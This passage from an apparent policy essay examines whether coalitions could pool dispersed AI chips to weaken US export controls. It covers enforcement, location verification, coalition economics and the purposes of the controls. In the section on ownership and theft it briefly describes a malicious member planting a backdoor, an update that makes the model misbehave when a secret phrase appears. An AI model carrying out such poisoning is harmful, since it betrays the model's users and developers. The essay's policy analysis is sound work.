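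Nvidia's chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of chips being smuggled to China, but Reuters reports that experts doubted this before the charges. Nvidia's supporters say that it may not have had verified evidence and can't follow every product after a sale. Both points can be true, since a server may pass through several companies before it reaches its final user.

### Megaspeed

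Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful renting from diversion. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it broke export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled against it.

Bloomberg's reporting, as relayed in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, found that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. By the same rough conversion, that is more than 110,000 accelerators. Buying them for a data centre in Singapore and renting them to Chinese customers was generally lawful, but sending them on to China without a licence would have been an offence. A supplier's sales records look much the same in either case, so investigators have to find out where the chips went and who used them.

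Enforcement against Megaspeed was slow. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on an internal list of forbidden customers the following month. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until November 2026, about seventeen months later. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. The Entity List applies to every supplier under American export law, whereas Nvidia's internal list bound only Nvidia.

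McGuire and BIS disagree about what the listing adds. McGuire points out that BIS left out a footnote, which it has used for other companies, that extends the restriction to foreign products made with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips, so he thinks the listing will have little effect. BIS says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful.

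BIS has the better argument for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. Under the listing, BIS also presumes it will refuse a licence, whereas the new rule for Singapore only requires it to review each application. The omission may matter for weaker chips, which the rule for advanced chips does not cover. One weaker chip contributes little to training, but a large number could be useful to a pool.

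### Training on Chinese-made chips

Until recently, Chinese developers used domestic chips mainly to run models and preferred Nvidia's for training, but this may be changing. AFP reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips to train its next flagship models. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips.

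Wu's statement is stronger evidence than the claim about DeepSeek, because he named his own company's project, while AFP doesn't attribute the DeepSeek claim to the company. But Wu has an interest in promoting Alibaba's chips, and it is unclear how many chips are involved or whether they are doing all of the training. A developer could pre-train a model on Nvidia chips, use domestic ones for reinforcement learning, and still say that it trained the model on domestic hardware. Both claims will be easier to judge if the developers publish technical reports with the finished models.

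Huawei's supply of chips is growing too. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He opposes new export controls and gives no source, but the figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for the whole year if production rises in the second half.

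More domestic chips would increase the computing power a Chinese coalition could pool, but they could also make joint training harder. If Alibaba trains on its own chips and DeepSeek on Huawei's, the two companies will write software for different hardware. To train one model together, they would have to make both systems run the same training procedure at compatible speeds.

### Has anyone in China pooled computing power?

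Several Chinese projects look like pooling, but whether they involve independent companies training one model depends on what is being shared.

The Chinese government has promoted a national computing network since 2022 through a programme called East Data, West Computing. It places data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, and connects them to users in the east. Such a network shares capacity as a cloud company does, by sending each job to a site with room for it. Ten companies could use ten sites without working on the same model, so the network's existence is not evidence of joint training. Its fast links and the experience it provides in managing distant sites could still help a coalition.

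The reported Chinese experiments with distant sites and mixed hardware were not joint training either. The developer that reportedly trained one model across several data centres controlled the whole run, so it didn't have to agree with a competitor about data, costs or ownership of the model. A cluster that mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips shows that its owner couldn't buy enough of one kind, but not that several owners contributed to it. The model developers and chip makers in the industry alliance are customers and suppliers, so they gain from each other's success. Rival developers would have to give up much more to share a training run.

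None of these examples shows that independent Chinese companies have trained a large model together. They could have done so privately, and a company that had lent chips to a competitor's project or used smuggled ones might have reasons not to announce it. Still, the executives and investors quoted by AFP describe the industry adapting through rented capacity and domestic chips.

### What scattering chips changes for enforcement

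Scattering chips affects enforcement after delivery, when an agency wants to know whether the chips are still where they should be and what they are being used for. It doesn't help a coalition get around a refused sale, because the coalition can't use chips that its members never obtained.

A very large training cluster is fairly easy to notice because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. Officials can also question its operator. Several smaller sites in different countries attract less attention, and their operators answer to different governments. Each operator may also know only its own part of the work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, concludes that rules on computing power must be designed to detect illicit distributed training. It recommends measures such as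 chip tracking, financial investigation and protection for informants.

Enforcement agencies have to find out both where each chip is and who benefits from its work. Most of the new technical effort has gone into locating chips.

### Location verification

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

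According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on each server, collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia operates. Chips from Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, works with the software but cannot provide this proof.

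The system judges location partly from delays in communication, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. The principle is simple. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

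If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. Slow equipment or an indirect cable can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than the cable allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor, and it can't identify a particular building. Knowing the country is usually enough for the main purpose of export controls.

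Coverage is a bigger weakness. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia's production in 2026 alone to be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will check locations during audits. The requirement will also apply to Nvidia's own customers, but a diverted chip may belong to someone who has no contract with the company. The software could still help in such cases if a chip's failure to report prompted an inspection.

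Location verification does little to prevent remote access or joint training. As TecnoAndroid points out, knowing where an accelerator is doesn't show who uses its computing power. If a data centre in Malaysia trains part of a model for a Chinese company, every chip can be where its licence says. Verification would make it harder to build a pool from diverted chips, but it wouldn't detect one that used properly delivered chips for a restricted company.

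### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor inventories of them, so that sellers and officials can detect diversion. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, citing people familiar with private negotiations, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress had not published the final text or the result of a vote. The measure seemed likely to pass, because the defence bill has passed every year for half a century.

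An earlier version of the Chip Security Act shows how much the Commerce Department would have to decide. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That text allows security mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible on the day the Act passed.

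Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should visit at random or at short notice, because a company that expects a visit can prepare for it. Her point is reasonable, although the word "periodic" still allows the department to choose surprise visits. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the Act passed in December 2026 with the one-year limit, sellers could ship another year's production before the requirement applied. The March text covers chips that are exported or transferred, so it might not cover those already in a foreign data centre unless they moved again.

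Chip companies have opposed the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by Townhall, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's product weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, since the company already monitors many chips and now wants to make foreign customers accept monitoring. But the chips it monitors belong to cooperative customers, and nobody has published evidence of how well the system works when the owner wants to hide something.

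The former congressman in Townhall fears that strict chip controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers. He compares them to Congress's 1998 decision to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, which foreign manufacturers responded to by building satellites without American parts. The comparison is stronger for bans on sales than for tracking, which still lets customers buy the best chips. Even so, some customers may object to software that reports to an American company, and governments may object on their behalf.

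The same package includes two related bills. The Match Act would tighten controls on the machines that make chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also act against remote access by Chinese AI companies. For coalitions, the remote-access measures may matter more than tracking, because they could give BIS clearer authority over computing services. Martin reports that Nvidia itself has asked Congress to write the remote-access rule into law.

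### Customer checks, informants and staff

Only someone who knows the customers can find out who benefits from a chip's work. The November 2026 rule therefore gives much of this job to chip sellers and data centres, which must ask about ownership and use. A data centre can see who pays for its machines, but it is less likely to know about an agreement between its customer and a third company, especially if the customer is doing only part of a larger training run.

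The checks also take up honest companies' time. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He accepted the aim of keeping out smugglers but worried about treating a whole region as suspect. He said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. This suggests resellers will cooperate with monitoring when it speeds up a licence, although he spoke on the day of Nvidia's announcement and had no experience of the new system.

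The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants foreign governments to help. In the summary of its rule, it warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible responses, including import restrictions and tighter licensing of chips. Such threats may work on a country that hopes to attract data centres, but they are less useful if its officials can't see the evasion either.

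Informants could fill some of the gaps. A large joint training run would involve engineers, managers and data-centre staff from every member, and any of them might know facts that no sensor records. In 2025 US senators introduced a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay informants a share of the fines collected because of their reports. The reward depends on collecting a fine, so it suits cases against companies with money or business in the United States. It offers less to an employee in China, who would face serious personal risks and whose employer might never pay an American fine.

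BIS will need people to act on all this information. It now has to review licence applications for five more countries and judge rentals case by case, and the Chip Security Act could add audits. Shifting the initial checks to companies reduces the work, but someone still has to test whether their answers are true. More staff might not have been enough in the Megaspeed case, where members of the administration publicly disagreed about who was responsible for the delay. Gulf News reports that Senator Pete Ricketts responded by proposing a bill to force a decision on the company within 30 days.

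Training runs are short compared with investigations. The Megaspeed inquiry had lasted about two years when BIS acted, whereas Epoch AI assumes that frontier runs take between two and nine months. A two-year investigation might still lead to a prosecution and stop further purchases, but a coalition's members would already have the trained model.

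## Would independent organisations have reason to pool?

Organisations may have enough chips between them and still have no good reason to pool them. A member of a coalition gives up its own use of its chips for months, and its return depends on what the other members do. Economists would call the joint model a threshold public good, because it exists only if enough members contribute. If the coalition publishes the weights, organisations that contributed nothing can use the model as freely as those that contributed.

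### A coalition of ten

Suppose ten organisations are considering a joint training run. Each would contribute computing time worth $10 million. That would buy about 2,300 H100s for 90 days at $2 per H100-hour, the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4. If fewer than eight organisations contribute, the run fails and the contributors lose what they put in. If it succeeds, the finished model is worth $30 million to each organisation that can use it.

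The table shows the result for one of the ten, depending on what the other nine do.

| Others that contribute | Result of contributing | Result of staying out if anyone may download the model | Result of staying out if only contributors may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | −$10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 7 | +$20 million | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | +$20 million | +$30 million | 0 |

The run is a good investment for the group. Eight members spend $80 million, and with open weights all ten together gain $300 million. But with open weights, a single organisation does better by contributing only if exactly seven others do, because the model then can't be trained without its chips. If eight others are already contributing, it saves $10 million by staying out.

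Two outcomes are therefore stable: either nobody contributes, or exactly eight do and two ride free. If the organisations can't see each other's decisions, they have to guess, and contributing pays on average only if

$30 million × chance that exactly seven of the other nine contribute > $10 million

The model is worth three times what an organisation would pay, so contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly seven of the other nine contribute is above one third. If each of the others contributes independently with probability p, that chance is 36 × p^7 × (1 − p)^2, which is highest when p is 7/9 and is then only 31%. An organisation that estimates the chance this way would never contribute unless the model were worth at least $33 million to it.

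If only contributors can use the trained model, the answer changes, because staying out earns nothing. Contributing pays off whenever at least seven others contribute. If each of the others is 80% likely to contribute, there is a 74% chance that at least seven will, and contributing gains about $12 million on average. Contributing breaks even when each is around 65% likely to join. At 50%, the run will almost certainly fail, and contributing loses $7 million on average.

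Restricted access therefore removes free-riding but not the fear that too few will join. A conditional pledge, under which nobody hands over any chips until eight members have signed, can deal with that fear. Combined with restricted access, the pledge makes signing safe as long as everyone who signs stays to the end, but a member that needs its chips back halfway through can still make the run fail. With open weights, two of the ten could still decline to sign and use the model anyway.

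The example also assumes that the model is worth as much to a member when others have it too. That is plausible for universities, but less so for companies that compete for the same customers. A model that nine rivals can also use gives a company little advantage over them, so its value to the company may fall below the $10 million cost. Companies can also earn money from spare chips by renting them to a single customer, which is much simpler than dealing with nine partners. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, writes that xAI is renting computing power to its rival Anthropic.

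### What a joint model has to beat

The $30 million should be the model's value beyond what members could have without pooling, and they can already get capable open-weight models for free. By Epoch AI's measure, these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months, but at only three months for certain capabilities, so the figure depends on what one measures.

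Suppose a free model already provides $22 million of the $30 million. The joint model then adds only $8 million, and a member that contributes loses $2 million even if seven others contribute. If free models lag the best closed ones by four months, a coalition that sets out to match today's best closed model also has only about four months before an equally good one is free. Frontier training runs take two to nine months, and the members would have to negotiate before starting one. They would therefore need to aim well above the current frontier, or want something that free models don't offer.

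Relying on openly released models has drawbacks. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for Llama prohibits most military uses, and they expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as models become more dangerous. That would affect only future models, since developers can't delete the copies people already have. In a statement published by the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, the computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that most of the world downloads the result while "almost no one shapes the process". A country whose language is poorly represented in the training text may find it worth paying for a say in that process.

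*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and argues that a country's strategy should depend on this gap and on the speed of progress. The same applies to coalitions. When the premium is small, members should use a free model. When it is large, they have more to gain from pooling but probably also more to do to catch up, because the premium grows when the leaders' extra computing power makes their systems noticeably better.

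### Who owns the model, and who could steal it?

Restricting access requires somebody to control the parameters, and the members have to agree on who that is. They also have to agree on the training data. The AI Alliance is trying to settle both questions in Project Tapestry, which it launched in April (AI Alliance, 2026).

Tapestry starts from a shared base model. Each member trains it further on its own data and sends back the parameter changes but not the data. Reviewers decide which changes to merge into the base, and members keep their own adapted versions. The principle, which the project's chief architect Christopher Nguyễn calls "anti-capture", is that no member should lose what it has built because another changes its strategy. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the plan would also let the project's maintainers undo an individual member's contribution.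 This is harder than in ordinary software because later training builds on earlier changes, so subtracting one of them doesn't remove everything the model learnt from it.

Anthony Annunziata, who chairs the AI Alliance, told the workshop in May 2026 that the main challenge was designing the collaboration rather than finding the computing capacity. That seems too optimistic for a project aiming at the frontier, given how few chips most organisations outside the largest companies have. But Tapestry's members might need less computing power if they build on an existing model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* site for technical contributors says the group may adopt an open-weight model as its first base, which would save most of the pre-training.

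Tapestry is still a plan. At the time of the workshop, the organisers had not yet exchanged updates between two or more sites, even as an experiment, and they expected the first models in 2027.

Theft is a harder problem, and it undermines restricted access in particular. In DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy of the model, so any member can keep it after a quarrel, sell it or publish it. One possible remedy is to give each site only part of the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides a model into blocks that different computers train separately. The aim was to save memory, but a member with only one block would also have little worth stealing.

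In a small test on ordinary text, BlockTrain's prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a conventional model. In simulations of slow connections, the model performed as well as it did with full participation when 86% of updates arrived in time, but its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did. These experiments were tiny by frontier standards and didn't test security. Members could also combine their blocks without the others' knowledge.

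A malicious member could damage the model. Anyone with the hardware could join the training of Covenant-72B, and the model still turned out well, so its validator can evidently filter out a good deal of careless or copied work. The validator offers less protection against a skilled saboteur, who could send an update that improves ordinary predictions but also teaches the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase.

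### Checking the work and paying for it

Members may also claim work they haven't done. Gensyn's *GPT@home* mentions that even SETI@home, where unpaid volunteers searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, had cheats. Prime Intellect could check the work of INTELLECT-2's volunteers with little computation, because a computer can check a finished text much faster than it can write one. There is no such shortcut for gradients, because repeating a training step takes as much arithmetic as doing it the first time. A coalition could therefore practically repeat only a sample.

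Ten institutions that know each other could rely more on contracts, shared logs and visits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a stronger safeguard, in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. This safeguard needs hardware features that were still in development when he wrote. It would also give every member a veto, so a run that needs only eight members' chips would still need all ten to consent.

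Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis propose to pay contributors in tokens (tradable digital units) or shares in the model. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for Pluralis, recognises the threshold problem that a network which produces nothing of value until it can train a large model may never grow large enough to do so. He suggests starting with small, useful models, such as ones that imitate a particular voice, and training larger ones on the same network as it grows. He adds that payment can attract enormous resources, citing Bitcoin's network, which used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022.

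Starting small is sensible, because each stage covers its own costs. The comparison with Bitcoin is less convincing. Bitcoin miners earn rewards as they go, and those rewards have value without anyone having to finish a joint product. Tokens for training can work the same way only if somebody buys them before the model has earned any money, which moves the risk of failure from the contributors to the buyers. If the network then gives the model away, it isn't clear how the buyers would make a return. Shares in a restricted model would have a clearer value, but the network would then have to stop participants from copying the model.

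Long left incentives and verification to later essays, and little evidence has appeared since. INTELLECT-1 relied on sponsors and Covenant-72B's participants earned rewards, but neither run tested whether a model can earn enough to repay the people who trained it.

### Coalitions of states

Governments are better placed than companies to solve these problems because they can sign treaties, fund work that makes no profit, and value a model for security as well as income. Proposals for joint projects differ mainly over who may use the model and who makes decisions.

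An "Airbus for AI", which Public AI (2025) is helping to develop, would be an international laboratory run by governments and companies together. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) explains that it would train a family of open-source base models and give them away as a kind of public utility. Countries that paid nothing would benefit as much as the founders, a problem Airbus doesn't have because airlines pay for its aircraft.

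Abecassis and colleagues want something closer to a club, whose members share control and have guaranteed access. They project that in 2026 the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion, rising to $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion in 2028. A group of rich countries could pay that, but staying at the frontier costs far more than reaching it once. Leicht estimates that staying there would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that even a programme focused on robotics and industry would need several hundred billion, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

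Leicht has argued both sides of this question. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns that countries would waste time and money by building their own frontier models, and recommends import deals, with weaker domestic models as a backup. In *The Moonshot*, he insists that a country that wants a sovereign strategy has to compete at the frontier, and dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". The disagreement is mostly about whether a country can trust its suppliers. If it can, it has cheaper options than a joint laboratory. The research group Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models.

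Belfield proposes a US-led partnership modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the costs and contribute chips, researchers and energy. As with the F-35, those that paid more could get earlier access. The United States would make the final decisions and host the main computers. Allies might use the AI model over a network, or licensed organisations in each country might receive its weights under supervision.

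This design avoids most of the problems in the example of ten. Non-members get no access, and one member is big enough to carry on if others leave. In exchange, the allies give up control. Belfield expects them to be notified and consulted but not to vote. He ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility. He also finds that spreading the computers over several countries would probably be less efficient and less secure.

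Countries and companies have agreed to more modest arrangements, and little of this involves linking chips in different places. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. By funding one organisation with its own cluster, they avoid slow links and arguments about whose chips did the work. India's BharatGen joined Tapestry in June 2026 and is helping to lead its work on distributed training, according to the AI Alliance. Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, have also made a commercial deal. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) treats the deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to the United States and China.

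Other cooperation has been about rules. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, and that Canada's AI minister wants like-minded countries to build AI together as well as govern it.

### Washington's hold over the members

Like Noetra's cluster, which depends on Nvidia, a coalition of American allies would train on American chips, so Washington could make joining less attractive for each ally. Brookings says it could do this through conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs, and pressure through military alliances. The Secretary of Commerce can already add countries to the five whose buyers mostly need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

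Such pressure is more effective when a project needs a minimum number of members. If it needs eight of ten, Washington has to dissuade only three, and it can choose the three most dependent on American protection. The others, expecting this, have less reason to commit. Belfield thinks allies could threaten to build a joint project without the United States, because they control much of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But he doubts that East Asian countries would carry out the threat while they rely on American forces to defend them against China.

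American officials have begun to discourage rival groupings, but it is unclear how far they will go. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter under which countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It isn't publicly known whether officials sent the letter. The department has since said publicly that trusted partners can't take part in initiatives that advance "a competing vision", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The main target is a Chinese-led organisation; Kazakhstan belongs to both it and Pax Silica. A joint laboratory of democracies would be a different case, but the wording is broad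 enough to worry its members.

Pressure can also give countries a reason to pool. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had given institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. In the example, a cut-off makes the alternative to a joint model less valuable, so the joint model is worth more. Leicht had already warned Washington in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that diplomatic pressure to buy American systems could backfire with countries that care about their independence.

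A threat from Washington to withhold models makes a joint project more attractive, but Washington can also threaten to withhold chips at the same time, which makes the project harder to carry out. To ignore the threat to chip supplies, a coalition would need a stockpile that would last years, or chips from elsewhere. Brookings suggests joint stockpiles of accelerators and more investment in Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, but concedes that these would not close the gap in computing power.

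European budgets don't yet show much urgency. In July 2026, the month after the cut-off, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that the public commitment had fallen since the EU announced the programme in February 2025.

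## Does pooling defeat the purpose of the controls?

Whether pooling defeats the controls depends on what they are for, and their supporters have given at least three purposes. One is to keep the United States ahead. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* treats chip controls and investment at home as the core of American AI strategy, and quotes President Trump's order of January 2025 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Another is to deny a rival a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, which was BIS's main concern in 2022. The controls could also be meant to limit how much a rival can use AI, whoever trained the model. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, suggested to ChinaTalk that if the infrastructure to run a model for a million uses is what matters, the argument becomes more about productivity and less about specific military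 uses.

A coalition could defeat one of these purposes and leave another intact.

### Keeping a lead

The case that pooling doesn't threaten an American lead has four steps:

1. Low-communication training doesn't create chips or reduce the number of operations a model needs.
2. The companies with the most chips can use the same methods.
3. The methods therefore leave the leaders' relative advantage in compute about where it was.
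4. Developers with more compute train better models, so controls on chips still preserve the lead.

Kryś and colleagues make a version of this argument. They expect the largest cloud companies to adopt any useful innovation in decentralised training quickly, and they don't expect export controls to become less relevant in the foreseeable future. They add that very fast memory, which often makes up nearly half the cost of the best chips, will continue to favour developers with more money.

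The first two steps are sound. Google developed DiLoCo, so the leaders have access to it. But the third step doesn't follow, because a company can adopt a method without gaining as much from it as others do.

The largest single site, Colossus 2, has 1,475 times as much computing power as any one of the twenty institutions with 1,000 H100s each. If the institutions pool their chips and lose 10% to 50% of the work, they have the equivalent of 10,000 to 18,000 H100s at one site, and the ratio falls to between 82 and 148. Pooling therefore reduces the ratio for each member by a factor of 10 to 18. The owner of Colossus 2 can't make a similar gain by pooling its chips, because they are already together.

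Leaders do benefit in other ways. In Google's simulation of failing chips, dividing a run among independent groups of chips gave about 1.5 times as much useful time. Linking sites also lets a company keep growing when no single place can supply enough electricity. These gains are valuable but much smaller than a factor of ten, at least until electricity becomes the main limit on growth.

The defenders' conclusion can survive this, because a coalition gets its large gain only once. After the twenty have joined, they need new partners or new chips to grow further. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a factor of 10 to 18 is worth

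ln(10) / ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years to ln(18) / ln(5) ≈ 1.8 years

of that growth. After that, the coalition is as far behind as each member was at the start. Large Chinese companies would gain less from pooling, since there are few of them. Three equal sites would gain at most a factor of three, or about eight months of growth at the frontier.

### Does more compute still mean a better model?

The fourth step is usually true but has exceptions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, where more developers can afford a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, where each developer can train a better model for the same money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction earlier for methods that need less data. Both effects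 happen together, so a small developer may reproduce last year's best model while a large one moves ahead again.

The leader loses this advantage if performance on the task has a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute has almost nothing left to gain. But in direct competition, a small difference in performance can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit. Some military uses may be similar, but others may only require a model that is good enough.

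Leaders may even gain more than others from the same new method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, they estimate that all the improvements they studied from the period 2012 to 2023 together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at the scale of large training runs in 2023, but by a factor of only about 20 for a small run of 10^16 FLOP.

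If future methods behave the same way, the developer with the most compute will benefit most. But the experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the result involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. A serious coalition would also work at around 10^25 FLOP or more, where the transformer's advantage is already very large. The experiments can't show how much more a leader gains at 10^27 FLOP.

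The controls can work without stopping every attempt to combine chips, according to Harithas at CSIS. He writes that they aim to make the minimum cost of competing so high that "cobbled-together strategies collapse under their own weight", rather than to impose a perfect embargo. He expects this to happen only as training runs grow to millions of chips, so to refute him a coalition would have to keep up with the frontier throughout that growth, not just match it for a year.

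### The argument about who can train

Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a related defence. Heim and Pilz told the magazine that fears about governments losing track of frontier training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply enough compute, even across several locations. Spreading a run over more buildings doesn't increase the number of owners unless several organisations form a coalition, and no known coalition has come close to the frontier.

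In the same article, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, called it almost impossible to train a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers. Covenant-72B is much larger than the models trained in distributed runs at that time but still far from the frontier, so his judgement still holds. The "yet" in the title referred to reinforcement learning, which might be easier to distribute.

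Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected a larger political effect. He wrote that decentralised training "will alter the political economy of superintelligence", because much AI policy is based on the assumption that very few organisations can each gather enough compute to train powerful systems. He also predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. The Covenant-72B report appeared in March 2026, so he was about right on the size, and his date was at most slightly early. In *Import AI 410* (Clark 2025), he took a $50 million investment in Nous Research as a sign that systems trained this way had a better chance of reaching the scale needed to compete with proprietary models.

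Advocates of decentralised AI often care more about being independent of the largest companies than about beating them. Toth and Oprisa, who work for the start-up Spheroid Labs, say they want more AI work to be possible without a giant cloud provider. An advocate writing in Fair Observer argues that objections about feasibility, cost and scale have been overcome one by one, and cites Epoch AI's figures on the faster growth of decentralised runs. Epoch AI itself doubts that the growth can last. The advocate also concedes Clark's point that decentralised training is still behind the frontier.

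Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. Clark and the advocates are mainly interested in how many organisations can train a capable model, while Kryś and colleagues are discussing who will train the best one. Both sides could be right, since more organisations could train capable models while the same few companies continue to train the best ones.

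### Denying a fixed capability

Critics have a stronger case if the purpose is to keep a rival from ever reaching a certain level of capability. Better methods reduce the compute needed for that level each year. If a coalition keeps its chips and can learn the new methods, the requirement will eventually fall to what it has, so the controls will only delay it.

Suppose a capability needs C operations when a leader first reaches it, and this requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C / g^t. A coalition that can perform K operations in a run reaches the capability when the two are equal, which gives

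delay in years = ln(C / K) / ln(g) = ln(gap) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If efficiency triples each year, a coalition with a tenth of the necessary compute waits 2.1 years, and one with a thousandth waits 6.3 years. A gap a hundred times larger only triples the wait because the gains compound.

The twenty institutions could perform between 3 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so their gap to Grok 4 is between 9 and 16. At threefold gains, they could match it 2.0 to 2.5 years after its release in July 2025, or between mid-2027 and early 2028. One institution alone has a gap of about 160 and would wait 4.6 years. Pooling brings the date forward by

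ln(number of equal members × distribution efficiency) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

which is 2.1 to 2.6 years here. This saving doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. It does depend on the speed of progress, in a way that weakens the critics' case against pooling in particular. The faster the requirement falls, the sooner each member could reach the capability by itself, and the less time pooling saves.

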